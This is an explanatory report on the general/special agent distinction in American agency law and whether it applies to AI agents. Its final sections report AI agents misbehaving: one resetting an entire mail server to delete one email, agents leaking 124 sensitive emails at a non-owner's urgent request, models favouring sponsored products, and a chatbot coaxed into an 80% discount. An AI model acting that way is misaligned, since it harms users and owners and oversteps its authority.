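# General and special agents in agency law, and what the distinction means for AI agents

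## What general and special agents are in law

Agency law governs people, called agents, who act on behalf of others, called principals. Anyone an agent deals with on the principal's behalf is a third party. American courts and legal writers long sorted agents into two classes. Roughly, a general agent holds a standing position, such as managing a shop, while a special agent has a particular job, such as finding a buyer for one house. The distinction mattered most when an agent had disobeyed orders and a court had to decide whether the principal must honor an unwanted deal. AI agents are programs built on an AI model that plan and take actions for a user. They now raise similar questions, although being called agents does not determine their legal status.

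### Principal, agent and third party

Most of agency law is common law, which judges make by deciding cases, rather than statute. Lawyers who want the rules in one place usually turn to a Restatement, a summary of American common law from the American Law Institute, a private organization of judges, practitioners and professors. Courts often follow a Restatement, but it is not itself law. The Institute has issued three on agency. The first two, from 1933 and 1958, define general and special agents in the same words, as DeMott notes in *The Contours and Composition of Agency Doctrine* (2014). The Restatement (Third) of 2006 dropped the formal distinction.

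Under section 1 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law (Second) Agency* (1958), two people are principal and agent when one consents that the other shall act "on his behalf and subject to his control" and the other agrees to do so. They need no written contract, and the agent may be unpaid. Kleinberger's *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (2011) gives as examples the manager of an apartment building, who accepts a tenant for the owner, and John Alden, who in Longfellow's poem agrees to court Priscilla for a shy friend. Courts judge consent by how a reasonable person would interpret each side's words and conduct, not by private intentions. By this test, according to Kleinberger, Henry II made agents of the barons who heard him wish aloud to be rid of Thomas Becket.

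Control means that the principal may tell the agent what to do and what not to do. Under § 8.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent must obey the principal's lawful instructions and act only within the authority the principal has given. The agent also owes the principal a fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally for the principal's benefit. For example, someone who buys supplies for a restaurant may not keep a gift from the wholesaler unless the owner knows the facts and consents. According to DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement (Third) as its Reporter, a person who owes no fiduciary duty, or whom the principal has no power to control, is not an agent. She describes an agent as an extension of the principal rather than a substitute.

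### How an agent binds a principal

An agent with authority can make a contract that binds the principal as if the principal had made it. An agent has actual authority to do something when the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done toward the agent, that the principal wants it done. A bakery owner who tells an assistant to order fifty kilos of flour from the mill gives the assistant actual authority to place that order.

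Implied authority is the part of actual authority that the principal does not spell out but the agent can reasonably understand from the instructions and the situation. A teaching text on Open Casebook gives the example of a mechanic asked to repair a car's brakes. The mechanic needs no separate permission to pick up a half-inch socket and can presumably order the necessary parts, but the request would hardly allow the mechanic to open a research laboratory for new braking technology at the car owner's expense.

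An agent has apparent authority when a third party reasonably believes the agent is authorized to act and that belief is traceable to the principal. Suppose the bakery owner tells the mill that the assistant does all the ordering, then privately caps orders at $500. The cap is an undisclosed limit, meaning one the third party does not know about. If the assistant orders $800 of flour, the assistant lacks actual authority and breaches a duty to the owner, but the mill can still hold the owner to the contract because it reasonably relied on what the owner said. If the owner had never dealt with the mill, the assistant could not have created apparent authority by claiming to have it.

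### The definitions in § 3

Under § 3 of the Restatement (Second), a general agent has authority for "a series of transactions involving a continuity of service". A special agent has authority for "a single transaction or a series of transactions not involving continuity of service" (both quoted in Crespi 2005, *The Proposed Abolition of Inherent Agency Authority by the Restatement (Third)*).

Whether an agent is general or special depends on how many transactions the agent has authority to conduct and whether the service is continuous. An agent with authority for only one transaction is always special. An agent with authority for many is general if the service is continuous and special otherwise.

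The number of transactions can be hard to count because one transaction can involve a lot of activity. In *Special Agency*, a survey of the case law, Pollitt (1932) found cases in which courts treated agents as special even though their one job required many separate contracts. In a 1928 Arkansas case, two apple owners had each sent an agent to the same town to sell a carload of fruit. The apples flooded the market, and the agents agreed to pool the two loads and split the profits. The court held that both were special agents, though selling a carload of apples must have taken many sales. Pollitt briefly raised the question of whether a salesman in a chain grocery store would then be a special agent too.

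Continuity of service is the better guide. In its account of § 3, the California Department of Real Estate's *Agency*, a chapter of guidance for brokers, says that general agents tend to be an integral part of a business and do not need additional authorization for each transaction. Pollitt quotes a similar, earlier comment from a draft of the first Restatement, which said that a general agent might represent the principal in a class of acts, in a variety of acts, or in "the same act repeatedly, but by virtue of one authorization". So the salesman of apples by the carload is special if his appointment ends when the load is sold, and the grocery salesman is probably general, since he will be selling apples again tomorrow under the same appointment.

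Neither definition mentions how much discretion the agent has. Broad power may be a sign that someone holds a continuing position, but it is not part of the test. Under the draft comment, endless repetition of one act counted the same as a variety of acts.

Many other definitions focus on the breadth of the agent's authority. In Lumen Learning's textbook summary, a general agent has authority for "a broad range of transactions". In *Davis v. Gordon* (1891), a Virginia court required a general agent to have authority to do all the acts connected with a particular trade, business or employment, and contrasted this with authority to do a single act. Some textbooks add a "universal agent", who may do anything that a principal can lawfully delegate, such as a relative given a general power of attorney by a soldier going overseas. Pollitt thought this type was rare.

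The two approaches agree in ordinary cases. A store manager is a general agent under both, because her powers are broad and continuous. She orders stock, hires staff and deals with customers under one standing appointment.

A broker hired only to find a buyer for a house is a special agent, because all the work belongs to one transaction, even if it takes months and dozens of conversations. In Saylor Academy's *Relationships between Principal and Agent*, a seller named Sam tells his agent, Alberta, that the price may be no less than $150,000. Alberta finds someone willing to pay $160,000 and signs the contract of sale. Her signature does not bind Sam, because he authorized her only to find a buyer, not to sell the house. A broker with a power of attorney to sell the house and sign every document can do much more, but is still a special agent under § 3 because there is only one sale.

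A friend who agrees to bid at a single car auction is a special agent too. In an example from a business-law textbook published by the CAUL OER Collective, the friend has instructions to bid no more than 15,000 kina and bids 20,000. The ceiling limits the friend's authority, but the friend would be a special agent even without it, because the errand ends with the auction. If a car dealer sent the same friend to auctions now and then, with fresh instructions each time, the friend would still be a special agent, since the series of transactions would arguably lack continuity of service. A standing arrangement to attend every Saturday and buy for the dealer's lot would make the friend a general agent.

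The two approaches give different results for a clerk who spends years selling bus tickets at a fixed price and may do nothing else. On a definition by breadth, she seems a poor candidate for a general agent, because she has less discretion than almost anyone in the company. Under § 3 she is a general agent, because her sales are a series of transactions made in continuous service under one appointment. "General" in § 3 does not mean "powerful", so the broker with the power of attorney is a special agent despite being able to dispose of a house.

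### What followed from the label

As Pollitt notes, the distinction between general and special agents does not affect whether the principal is bound so long as the agent keeps within actual authority. It mattered when an agent exceeded that authority and the third party still wanted to hold the principal to the deal.

For general agents, the main rule was § 161 of the Restatement (Second). It applied where the third party knew that the agent was acting for someone, even if they didn't know for whom. The principal was liable for acts done on the principal's account that "usually accompany or are incidental to" the transactions the agent had authority to conduct. This held even if the principal had forbidden the act, provided that the third party reasonably believed the agent had authority and had no notice to the contrary. Crespi classes this as a form of inherent agency power, the Restatement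 (Second)'s name for power that comes from the agency relation alone.

DeMott recounts an example that the drafters of the first Restatement argued over. The owner of a grocery business appoints a manager and tells him never to buy sugar. The manager buys sugar for the business from a supplier who had never heard of the business. The owner has made no statement to the supplier, so apparent authority in its narrow sense is hard to find. Under § 161 the owner must still pay, because buying sugar is a usual part of running a grocery and the supplier had no notice of the ban. The practical argument for the rule is that a manager would be of little use if every supplier had to telephone the owner before accepting an order.

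Writing for the Indiana Supreme Court in *Menard, Inc. v. Dage-MTI, Inc.*, Justice Sullivan (2000) applied the conditions of § 161 one at a time. The board of Dage, an electronics manufacturer, had told its president to solicit offers for 30 acres of company land and bring any offer back for approval. He signed a contract to sell the land to Menard, a home-improvement chain, for $1,450,000.

The court found the first condition met: such a sale usually accompanied the president's authorized work, since he had run the company for years with little oversight and had bought land without board approval before. Menard had heard early on that the president needed approval, but the president later assured him that he had it, and the court thought it reasonable for Menard to believe a president and board member. That was generous to Menard, since an agent's own assurances cannot create apparent authority.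 Finally, nobody had told Menard that the president could only solicit offers. The court held Dage to the sale. It also remarked that a company president is not a "prototypical" general or special agent, so the case better illustrates how the conditions work than who counts as a general agent.

The words "usually accompany or are incidental to" limit § 161 to acts that normally go with the agent's job. The ticket clerk is a general agent, so she might bind the bus company to a refund that a private instruction had forbidden, but she could not bind it to the purchase of a bus.

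Special agents came under § 161A. Crespi, citing a comment to § 161, reports that they too could have some inherent power, "but to a much more limited extent" than general agents. A special agent's unauthorized contract usually did not bind the principal, so the third party bore the risk of an undisclosed limit on the agent's authority. In *Murray v. Standard Pecan Co.* (1923), for example, an agent had authority to sell a company's shares at par value and to fill in the buyer's name, the number of shares and the date. He also wrote on the back of a certificate that the company would buy the shares back. The Illinois Supreme Court held that this promise did not bind the company, because anyone who deals with a special agent must find out how far the agent's authority extends.

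A principal could still be liable for a special agent's unauthorized act on other grounds. The Restatement (Second)'s definition of apparent authority covers both classes of agent. So does its rule of estoppel, under which a principal can be liable for intentionally or carelessly causing a third party's mistaken belief. A principal could also ratify the deal by approving it afterward. The friend's bid of 20,000 kina should not bind a principal who has had no contact with the auction house, but it might well bind one who had telephoned beforehand to say that the friend's bids were good.

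The label could also matter for smaller questions, such as whether an agent may accept payment. Under the 2009 version of California's Civil Code reproduced by Justia, a general agent for selling goods may accept the buyer's payment if the principal has entrusted the agent with the goods. A special agent may accept payment on delivery, but not afterward. A buyer who paid a special agent a week after delivery could therefore have paid someone with no authority to take the money.

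Whether a court labelled an agent general or special could decide a case. Pollitt describes a 1932 New Jersey decision about an insurer's agent whose power of attorney allowed him to write bonds of up to $15,000. He wrote one for $21,881.31 and signed it as "Attorney in Fact". The court reasoned that this signature marked him as a special agent, so anyone dealing with him should have asked about his limits. It held that the $15,000 ceiling bound even people who had never seen it, and the insurer won. Pollitt preferred the reasoning of New York's highest court, which in a 1928 case about a surety company's agent had not accepted that a power of attorney makes its holder a special agent.

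## Why the Restatement (Third) set the distinction aside

The people who wrote the first Restatement already had doubts about the distinction between general and special agents. In 1928 Floyd Mechem, who led the drafting, and his advisers tested their rules on hypothetical cases. The grocery manager who must not buy sugar comes from their meeting of August 5, according to the minutes, which DeMott has reviewed. In the advisers' version, the manager goes to a seller who has never heard of the business and says that he has authority to buy sugar for its owner. The question was whether the owner must pay.

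Mechem answered no, while Warren Seavey, the adviser who later took over the project, and two others answered yes. The Institute's director, William Draper Lewis, was "not prepared to make any answer".

Under Mechem's definitions, the manager had neither actual nor apparent authority, because the owner had forbidden the purchase and communicated nothing to the seller. Seavey, starting from the decided cases, thought courts were already holding principals liable when agents of this kind disobeyed orders, and he wanted the Restatement to recognize that liability. Mechem feared that recognizing it would intrude on principals' rights.

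The advisers then considered a version in which the manager runs the shop under his own name. The seller takes him for the owner, sells him sugar on credit and never gets paid. This time Mechem gave no answer, while Lewis and all the advisers thought the real owner should pay, though for different reasons. Judge John Beach said that by setting things up this way, the owner had represented to sellers that the manager owned the business. Judge Marvin Rosenberry reasoned similarly that the owner had "manifested to the world" that the manager had an owner's powers. Seavey thought that, regardless of appearances, whoever controls a business and benefits from it should pay for the expected consequences of running it.

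In October the advisers discussed the labels. Frederick Green thought the difference between a special and a general agent mattered "only in an evidential way", as evidence of the position the agent held. Beach doubted that it marked "any real line of cleavage". On Green's view, the useful question about the sugar is whether grocery managers normally buy it. The label "general agent" indicates only that the manager probably holds a job that carries such powers. Despite these doubts, the Restatement of 1933 included both definitions.

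### From the "third bottle" to inherent agency power

Mechem's group put the awkward cases in what it called "the third bottle", DeMott writes, presumably because actual and apparent authority filled the first two. In each case an agent had disobeyed orders and a court had held the principal liable, even though neither kind of authority seemed to fit and estoppel did not. Besides the two sugar cases, the group discussed agents who issued bills of lading against instructions. A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for goods, and it can pass from one holder to the next. Seavey pointed out that a later holder may not know the agent who signed it exists, so it is hard to say the holder relied on the agent's apparent authority.

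Mechem died in December 1928 with the argument unsettled. Seavey succeeded him, and under the 1933 Restatement the owner was liable in both sugar cases. The power behind these results still had no proper name in 1956, when Seavey presented a draft of the Restatement (Second) to the Institute's members. They considered several names, including "anomalous agency power", which Mechem's son Philip suggested, and settled on "inherent agency power". Section 8A of the published Restatement defines it as a power that comes "solely from the agency relation" and exists to protect people who deal with an agent or are harmed by one.

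That definition gives little idea of how far the power extends. The comments, Crespi explains, justify the power by fairness to the people who deal with agents and by commercial convenience, which also benefits employers as a class. Judge Learned Hand had relied on convenience in a 1917 opinion that Justice Sullivan quotes at length. An agent for Thomas Edison's company was told to engage a singer only for recitals that he could later persuade record dealers to book, but he engaged her for a tour without that condition. Hand upheld the jury's verdict for the singer, reasoning that the purpose of delegating authority is "to avoid constant recourse by third persons to the principal".

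The label "general agent" mattered because principals were most likely to be liable when a general agent exceeded secret limits on its authority. Section 161 covered general agents whose principals were known to exist. Sections 194 and 195 covered hidden principals, and Crespi traces them to an English case very like the second sugar hypothetical.

In *Watteau v. Fenwick* (1892), a firm of brewers had taken over a beerhouse from its owner, Humble, and kept him on as manager. His name stayed over the door and on the license. The brewers allowed him to buy only bottled ales and mineral waters, and were to supply everything else. For some years he also bought cigars and Bovril, a beef extract, on credit from a supplier who had never heard of the brewers. The supplier sued the brewers when he discovered that they owned the business.

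The brewers' lawyer argued that they could not have presented Humble as their agent to someone who did not know they existed. Justice Wills held them liable anyway. He wrote that a principal answers for acts "within the authority usually confided to an agent of that character", whatever limits the principal and agent have privately agreed. He compared the brewers to a dormant partner, who has a share in a firm but takes no active part. Such a partner cannot use a private agreement to escape debts that the active partner incurs in the ordinary way. If hidden owners could do so, Wills thought, the supplier would lose every case of this kind.

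The decision is hard to justify by appearances alone, because the supplier had trusted only Humble's credit and the court gave him a second debtor he hadn't counted on. Later English courts have been reluctant to follow it. Seavey's theory explains the decision more easily, because the brewers controlled the beerhouse and took its profits, and a beerhouse can be expected to buy cigars.

### A third party who knows of the limit

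If the sugar seller had heard about the owner's ban, he would lose under § 161, which protects only people without notice. Section 8A has no such condition. DeMott objects that inherent agency power, stated so generally, could bind a principal to a deal even when the third party knew that the agent lacked authority. An agent is supposed to represent the principal, and it is hard to see how he does so when he and the third party both know that the principal has not agreed.

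Her example is *Menard v. Dage-MTI*, the Indiana case in which a company president, Arthur Sterling, sold 30 acres without his board's approval. Sterling had said early on that he needed approval, and Menard had further warning. The board had rejected an earlier offer from Menard for part of the land, and Sterling had told Menard's agent that board members objected to its terms.

The majority accepted that this knowledge destroyed any apparent authority. Justice Sullivan wrote that it would also have defeated Menard's claim if Menard had been dealing with a junior employee or a typical general or special agent. But a president's power came from his office, and only "actual and specific notice" to the contrary would defeat a claim based on it. Chief Justice Shepard, dissenting, thought the ruling would leave "most corporate lawyers wondering what the law actually is". The majority had relied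 partly on a clause in the contract stating that its signers had authority to sign. Shepard pointed out that the first agreement, which the board rejected, had contained the same clause, and nobody claimed that agreement was binding.

DeMott objects that a company in Dage's position would have to keep reminding people that its old restrictions still applied. *Menard* is less damaging to § 161 than it would otherwise be, because the Reporter's notes to the Restatement (Third) describe the result as one that "appears to outrun" even the Restatement (Second). Dage was also partly at fault, since it waited 104 days after learning of the contract before telling Menard there was a problem. A court could have asked whether that silence misled Menard, and it would not have had to give the president a special power to overcome his own warnings.

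### What replaced it

The Restatement (Third) dropped inherent agency power and the formal distinction between general and special agents together. Comment d to § 2.01 acknowledges that many cases use these terms, but adds that "the labels matter less than the underlying circumstances that warrant their application". Green had said much the same in 1928.

Most of the change depends on the meaning of "manifestation". A principal creates apparent authority through manifestations to third parties, but the first two Restatements never defined the term. In 1956 Seavey resisted a proposal to let apparent authority arise from placing an agent in a position that seems to carry it. So when an owner appointed a manager and said nothing more, courts disagreed about whether the manager's power beyond actual authority was apparent or inherent. According to Crespi, the Restatement (Second) itself supported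 both views. He found that the disagreement led to untidy opinions, but that the principal generally lost on either theory.

Under § 1.03 of the Restatement (Third), a person can manifest assent or intention through words "or other conduct". According to its comments, this includes putting an agent in a position that customarily carries certain authority. The appointment can therefore create the reasonable belief that § 2.03 requires for apparent authority. Neither section requires a court to count transactions or look for continuity of service.

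A third party who does not know there is a principal, like the beerhouse's supplier, cannot rely on apparent authority. The American Law Institute wrote § 2.06(2) for such cases. Under that section, a hidden principal may not use private instructions to reduce the agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have believed it to be if the principal had been disclosed.

DeMott suggests that a future scholar might see the new rules as a product of their time. The earlier Restatements mostly described dealings between individuals, often involving horses. Many principals are now organizations, and outsiders judge what an employee may do by the employee's job.

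### The sugar case under the new rules

If the seller knows that the owner has put the manager in charge of the grocery, the owner must pay under both the Restatement (Second) and the Restatement (Third), but the reasoning differs. Under the Third, a court doesn't need § 161, because §§ 1.03 and 2.03 treat the appointment as the owner's statement to the seller that the manager may do what grocery managers normally do.

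The outcome is less certain if the seller has only the manager's word, as in the 1928 hypothetical. DeMott thinks the new rules can handle this case without inherent agency power, because appointing the manager was a manifestation. The seller must still trace his belief to that appointment, which should be easy if he has visited the shop and seen the manager running it. If a stranger walked in claiming to manage a grocery, the owner could argue that the seller's belief came from the stranger alone. According to DeMott and Tan in *An Overview of Agency Doctrine* (2025), that argument may fail if the principal has made the agent its sole point of contact. Section 161 required a reasonable belief but did not say that the seller had to trace it to the owner, so a few sellers might do worse under the new rules.

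If the manager trades under his own name, the owner must pay under either Restatement. Under section 2.06(2), the owner cannot rely on the secret ban because the seller, if he had known about the owner, would have expected a grocery manager to have authority to buy sugar. The beerhouse's supplier would recover the price of his cigars for the same reason.

A seller who knows of the ban loses under § 2.03 because he cannot reasonably believe the manager has authority. He would also have lost under § 161. The new rules change the result only if a court would have used § 8A to go beyond § 161, as the Indiana court did for a company president. Even that court would not have done so for an ordinary general agent such as the grocery manager.

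Dropping the labels matters more when the agent is hired for a single job. Suppose the owner hires a professional buyer for one trip to stock the shop and privately tells her not to buy sugar, but she buys it anyway. She is a special agent under § 3, so the Restatement (Second) would usually leave the loss with the seller unless the owner had given him some reason to trust her. The seller has a better chance under the Restatement (Third). The owner should have to pay if the seller knows that the owner hired her and buyers hired for such trips customarily buy sugar. Crespi thinks the results generally stay the same under the new rules, but notes special agents as a possible exception. The difference may be small in practice, because a court could already have found apparent authority by reading the older rules generously.

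### The case for the older approach

The danger DeMott saw in inherent agency power had rarely materialized in court. Steven Fishman, whose 1987 article Crespi regards as the definitive critique, feared that judges would hold principals to unauthorized contracts as freely as they hold employers liable for employees' torts. Unlike most victims of crimes or accidents, a seller chooses to deal with the agent and can ask questions first. Yet when Fishman reviewed almost thirty years of cases, he found that the doctrine did not appear to have increased principals' losses. He still wanted to replace it with a broad reading of "manifestation", partly so that courts would no longer have to distinguish general agents from special ones.

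Kornelia Dormire objected in 2001 that this reading stretches the word too far. An owner who tells a seller "my manager may buy sugar" has made a statement about the manager's authority, but if the owner merely hires a manager, he has made no such statement and the seller is relying on what he knows of the grocery trade. Dormire thought the two cases were different in kind and that the law should distinguish them. Crespi agreed that they differ but did not think courts could apply the distinction consistently, and saw little point in their trying when the owner would be liable either way.

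Matthew Ward argued in 2002 that some third parties would lose out. One of his examples was *Croisant v. Watrud*, a 1967 Oregon case. An accounting firm had prepared a client's taxes, and one of its partners later agreed to collect payments for her from a property sale and keep her financial records. The firm had never authorized this work, and the court did not find it customary for accountants. The court held the firm liable under § 8A because the client could reasonably believe that the work was within the partner's authority. Ward thought the firm would escape liability under the new rules, even with a broader idea of apparent authority.

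Crespi replied that the client could rely on estoppel under § 2.05 instead, since the firm had arguably been careless in not checking what its partner was doing. He is probably right that many such claims would survive, but some would be worth less. Dalley points out in *A Theory of Agency Law* (2011) that estoppel compensates the third party for a loss but does not create a contract. A sugar seller who could prove only estoppel might recover what he had spent on the order but not the profit he would have made from it. The client must also show that the firm was careless, or that it knew of her mistake and did nothing. Crespi worried that judges might read the estoppel rule so broadly that it brought back the unlimited liability Fishman had feared.

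Dalley gives inherent agency power a better foundation than § 8A did. DeMott had objected that it gave no reason why the principal should pay. Dalley argues that someone who chooses to do business through an agent benefits from that choice and should therefore bear its foreseeable costs. The grocery owner benefits from having a manager who can deal with suppliers while the owner is elsewhere. Suppliers will foreseeably treat the manager like any other grocery manager, so the owner should bear the risk of an unusual secret ban. This argument doesn't require treating the manager's hiring as a message to a seller the owner had never met.

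This is close to what Seavey said in 1928, but Dalley rejects his distinction between the two kinds of agent and sees no reason to limit inherent agency power to general agents. A realtor hired to help sell one house also has certain customary powers, and a homeowner who secretly restricts them creates the same risk as the grocery owner. The realtor's powers are narrower than a store manager's, but that affects only which acts bind the principal. The Restatement (Third) could therefore have been right to abandon the labels even if it was wrong to abandon inherent agency power.

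### Whether courts still use the labels

The labels still appear in American law. DeMott cites *Chicago Title*, a 2013 Washington case in which a general agent did something that was unlawful but customary in the industry at the time. The court reached the same result under the Restatement (Second) and the Restatement (Third).

More recent accounts of agency law tend to start from concepts other than the distinction between general and special agents. DeMott and Tan explain a principal's responsibility to third parties through actual authority, apparent authority and ratification, and say that apparent authority decides many recent cases. *Sugar v. Wang*, a July 2025 appeal in New Jersey, concerned a contract to sell property in Jersey City. Riker Danzig's *NJ Appellate Division Contrasts Apparent Versus Actual Authority*, a law firm's summary, reports that the lower court had applied apparent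 authority when it should have applied actual authority, and that the appeal court sent the case back for a decision on the right ground.

Inherent agency power has faded too. H2O's *A Note on Inherent Authority* (2025), from a free online casebook, attributes this to other doctrines that cover most of the same cases. It suggests a court could now decide the beerhouse case by apparent authority. Under the Restatement (Third), § 2.06(2) fits better because the supplier did not know Humble was anyone's agent.

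California still has the distinction in its statutes. Section 2297 of the California Civil Code, enacted in 1872, defines an agent for "a particular act or transaction" as a special agent and all others as general agents. The California Department of Real Estate cites that section when it describes a broker's usual role as a special agency, generally without power to bind the client. The statute does not mention continuity of service, so an agent authorized to conduct several unconnected transactions, whom § 3 of the Restatement (Second) would class as special, could be a general agent in California.

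## Whether an AI agent can be classed as general or special

American law does not treat software as an agent of any kind, so an AI agent cannot be classed as a general or special agent. Kleinberger excludes machines and computer programs from being agents, even when they serve as intermediaries. Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, cite a comment in the Restatement (Third) about a parent who lets a child shop online. The child can be the parent's agent, but the computer is not, "because it is not a person".

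A person in this sense is anyone who can hold legal rights and owe legal duties, which includes companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that no AI system had that status by November 2026. Agency also requires the agent's consent, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) argues that software cannot have a consensual relationship with anyone. One party builds the software and another often deploys it, but the software never agrees to do the work.

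A user is still bound by a deal that the software makes. In another illustration from the Restatement (Third), an owner trains a dog to fetch beer from a store and pays later. The owner owes the money even though the dog is not an agent, because the owner bought the beer by means of the dog. Seng and Tan think the same reasoning applies to AI, and courts have long applied it to simpler machines. In 1933 an American appeals court held that a coin-operated gas dispenser could sell gas without a human taking part. The official comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute for the American states, describe an "electronic agent" as a tool of whoever uses it.

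If software is only a tool, it makes no difference whether it resembles a general or a special agent. The labels helped to decide who bore the loss when an agent exceeded its authority, and a tool has no authority.

### Ways around the objection

In *Artificial Agents*, Chopra and White expected the tool approach to survive for some time but thought it would become less realistic as software grew more independent. Under that approach, a contract made through the software always binds the operator, which is stricter than the rule for human agents. They set out an alternative that treats software as a legal agent without making it a person. The software would bind its operator when it acted within its actual or apparent authority, and the operator could disown anything else.

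They answer the personhood objection with an example from Roman law, under which slaves were not legal persons but could make contracts for their masters. They add that Anglo-American law requires only that the principal be willing to let the agent bind him, not that the two have a contract.

The Roman example shows that a legal system can have agents who are not persons, but it doesn't show that American common law does. It also doesn't resolve the issue of consent, because § 1 of the Restatement (Second) requires both the principal and the agent to agree. Chopra and White concede that the rule requiring an agent to be of sound mind would need adapting. Seng and Tan think the whole change would require legislation. *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, a later book by Chopra and White, goes further and argues for legal personhood.

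The labels could matter again if courts adopted the proposal. Suppose a grocery owner puts an AI agent in charge of ordering stock and secretly forbids it to buy sugar. The owner must pay for any sugar the agent orders under the tool approach, but could refuse under Chopra and White's approach unless the agent had apparent authority. Without apparent authority, a supplier could try to rely on § 161, but only if the AI agent counted as a general agent.

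Desai and Riedl avoid the question of status. They use agency law as "a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet", and look for ways to meet those goals in software. Whether or not an AI agent is a person, a user wants it to keep to its instructions, and a seller wants to know who will pay. One can likewise ask whether an AI agent's assignment resembles a general agent's without claiming that the software is legally an agent.

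To make the comparison, we still have to identify the principal, and Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, thinks AI agents in effect have more than one. Lee calls the companies that develop AI agents "shadow principals" because they keep extensive but partly hidden influence over what an agent does for its user. For example, a user might ask for the cheapest suitable hotel while the developer has instructed the agent to favor hotels that pay commission. For § 3, the user's instructions seem to be the relevant ones, since the user will owe the hotel money. But the developer can make the agent's real assignment differ from the one the user thought they had given. Lee wants to adapt agency law to deal with this, not abandon it.

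*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, cites evidence that the worry about commission is realistic. In tests of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The paper argues more broadly that AI agents cannot yet fulfill an agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. In one of its examples, an AI agent reset an entire mail server to delete a single email. In another, AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive information after someone other than their owner made an urgent-sounding request.

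Failures like these do not prevent classification. The grocery manager who bought forbidden sugar disobeyed his principal and was still a general agent. Cheong and colleagues make a stronger point about enforcement, that software has no money, reputation or freedom to lose. This would still be true of a better model that left the mail server alone. It is a good reason to doubt that software can owe an agent's duties at all, but it has no bearing on whether the software's assignment is a single errand or a continuing job.

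### Who applies the labels to AI

Writers on AI and agency law rarely seem to use "general agent" and "special agent" in their legal senses. Seng and Tan argue against legal agency for software without using either term. Desai and Riedl base their comparison on authority, loyalty and what third parties know. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) groups the problems under information asymmetry, authority, loyalty and delegation, and Cheong and colleagues take the duties one at a time. The omission is not surprising, since all of them draw on the Restatement (Third), which had already dropped the labels. The classifications below are therefore this report's own inferences from § 3 of the Restatement (Second), and none of these writers has endorsed them.

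Similar terms appear in descriptions of the AI agent market. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) distinguishes "generalist" agents, which can use a computer for many purposes, from "specialist" agents, which automate work in a particular field. It also mentions "hireable" agents, which companies sell as AI employees with their own character.

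It is easy to slide from these market terms to the legal ones. The argument would go like this:

1. A general agent has wide powers, and a special agent has narrow ones.
2. An AI system that can write, program, shop and negotiate has wide powers, while a program that can only reorder printer ink has narrow ones.
3. Therefore the versatile system is a general agent and the ink program is a special agent.

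Some textbooks define the terms as the first premise does, but under § 3 even a clerk who sells only bus tickets is a general agent. An ink program that has reordered cartridges for years under one instruction is in the same position.

The second premise is mistaken because what a system can do doesn't determine what someone has authorized it to do. A retired chief executive who agrees to bid for someone at one car auction might be able to run the auction house, but she has authority only to bid. So the argument fails for the versatile system even if one defines a general agent by breadth of authority.

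Distinguishing capability, autonomy, breadth of authority and continuity of service helps in classifying an AI agent. Capability is what the software could do if it had the necessary access. Autonomy is how far it proceeds without asking. Breadth of authority is the range of things the user has allowed it to do. Continuity of service is whether one appointment covers a continuing run of transactions. These can occur in almost any combination, as in these two examples.

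| | Program that reorders printer ink | Advanced AI model booking one holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very low | Very high |
| Autonomy | High, since it orders without asking | Low, if the user approves each booking |
| Breadth of authority | One product | Flights, hotels and activities |
| Continuity of service | Continues for years | Ends with the trip |
| Class by analogy with § 3 | General | Special |

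Gabison and Xian's categories mostly describe capability, so they do not match the legal classes. A specialist agent that processes and pays an insurer's claims all year would be a general agent under § 3. A generalist agent used once to sell a bicycle would be a special agent. The "hireable" agents come closest to a legal class, because a customer who wants an AI employee presumably wants it to keep working after the first task, though a customer could hire one for a single job.

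### Booking one holiday

Desai and Riedl imagine a user who tells an AI agent to plan and book a two-week trip to Bora Bora. The agent might have to make a dozen contracts with airlines, hotels and boat operators. The contracts all belong to one errand, so the agent is special, like the man who went to town to sell a carload of apples. It would still be special if it rebooked a canceled flight halfway through the trip, because its appointment ends when the user gets home.

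If the user came back every few months with a new trip and fresh instructions, the agent would arguably have a series of special assignments. If the user instead told the same software to handle all business travel from now on, it would be a general agent.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that the company providing a transactional AI agent could itself be the customer's legal agent. A company is a person and can consent, so the threshold objection would not apply, and one could apply § 3 to the job the customer gave the company. *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2024 ruling that Blycha and colleagues cite, gives some support for looking at the company. In that case, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that a vendor of AI screening software had acted as an employer's agent.

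It also matters whose AI agent the traveler is using. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of Cheong and colleagues' paper, gives the example of someone who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent for a flight from San Francisco to Seattle under $300. The AI does what the traveler wants, but the traveler is at best the third party. If the AI is anyone's agent, it is the airline's, and it would probably be a general agent because it would sell tickets to one customer after another.

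### Air Canada's chatbot

The chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* also worked for the airline. Jake Moffatt asked it about bereavement fares in 2022, after his grandmother died. It wrongly told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days, even after traveling. Air Canada refused the refund when he applied.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity, and called the argument "remarkable". In 2024 it found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the information was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees,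 for a total of C$812.02.

The chatbot was more like a general agent than a special agent, because it answered whoever visited the website and Air Canada did not authorize each conversation separately. However, § 3 requires authority to conduct transactions, and the chatbot may only have had authority to give information. The tribunal did not need to settle this point, because it held Air Canada responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

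In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should make businesses honor what their chatbots promise, because customers cannot tell which promises the business has authorized. This argument fits Moffatt, who asked an ordinary question through an official channel, but is weaker for a case Hinojosa takes from a social media post. A customer of a small British business reportedly spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and raise it to 80%, then placed an order worth thousands of pounds. That customer would have trouble showing a reasonable belief that the business had agreed.

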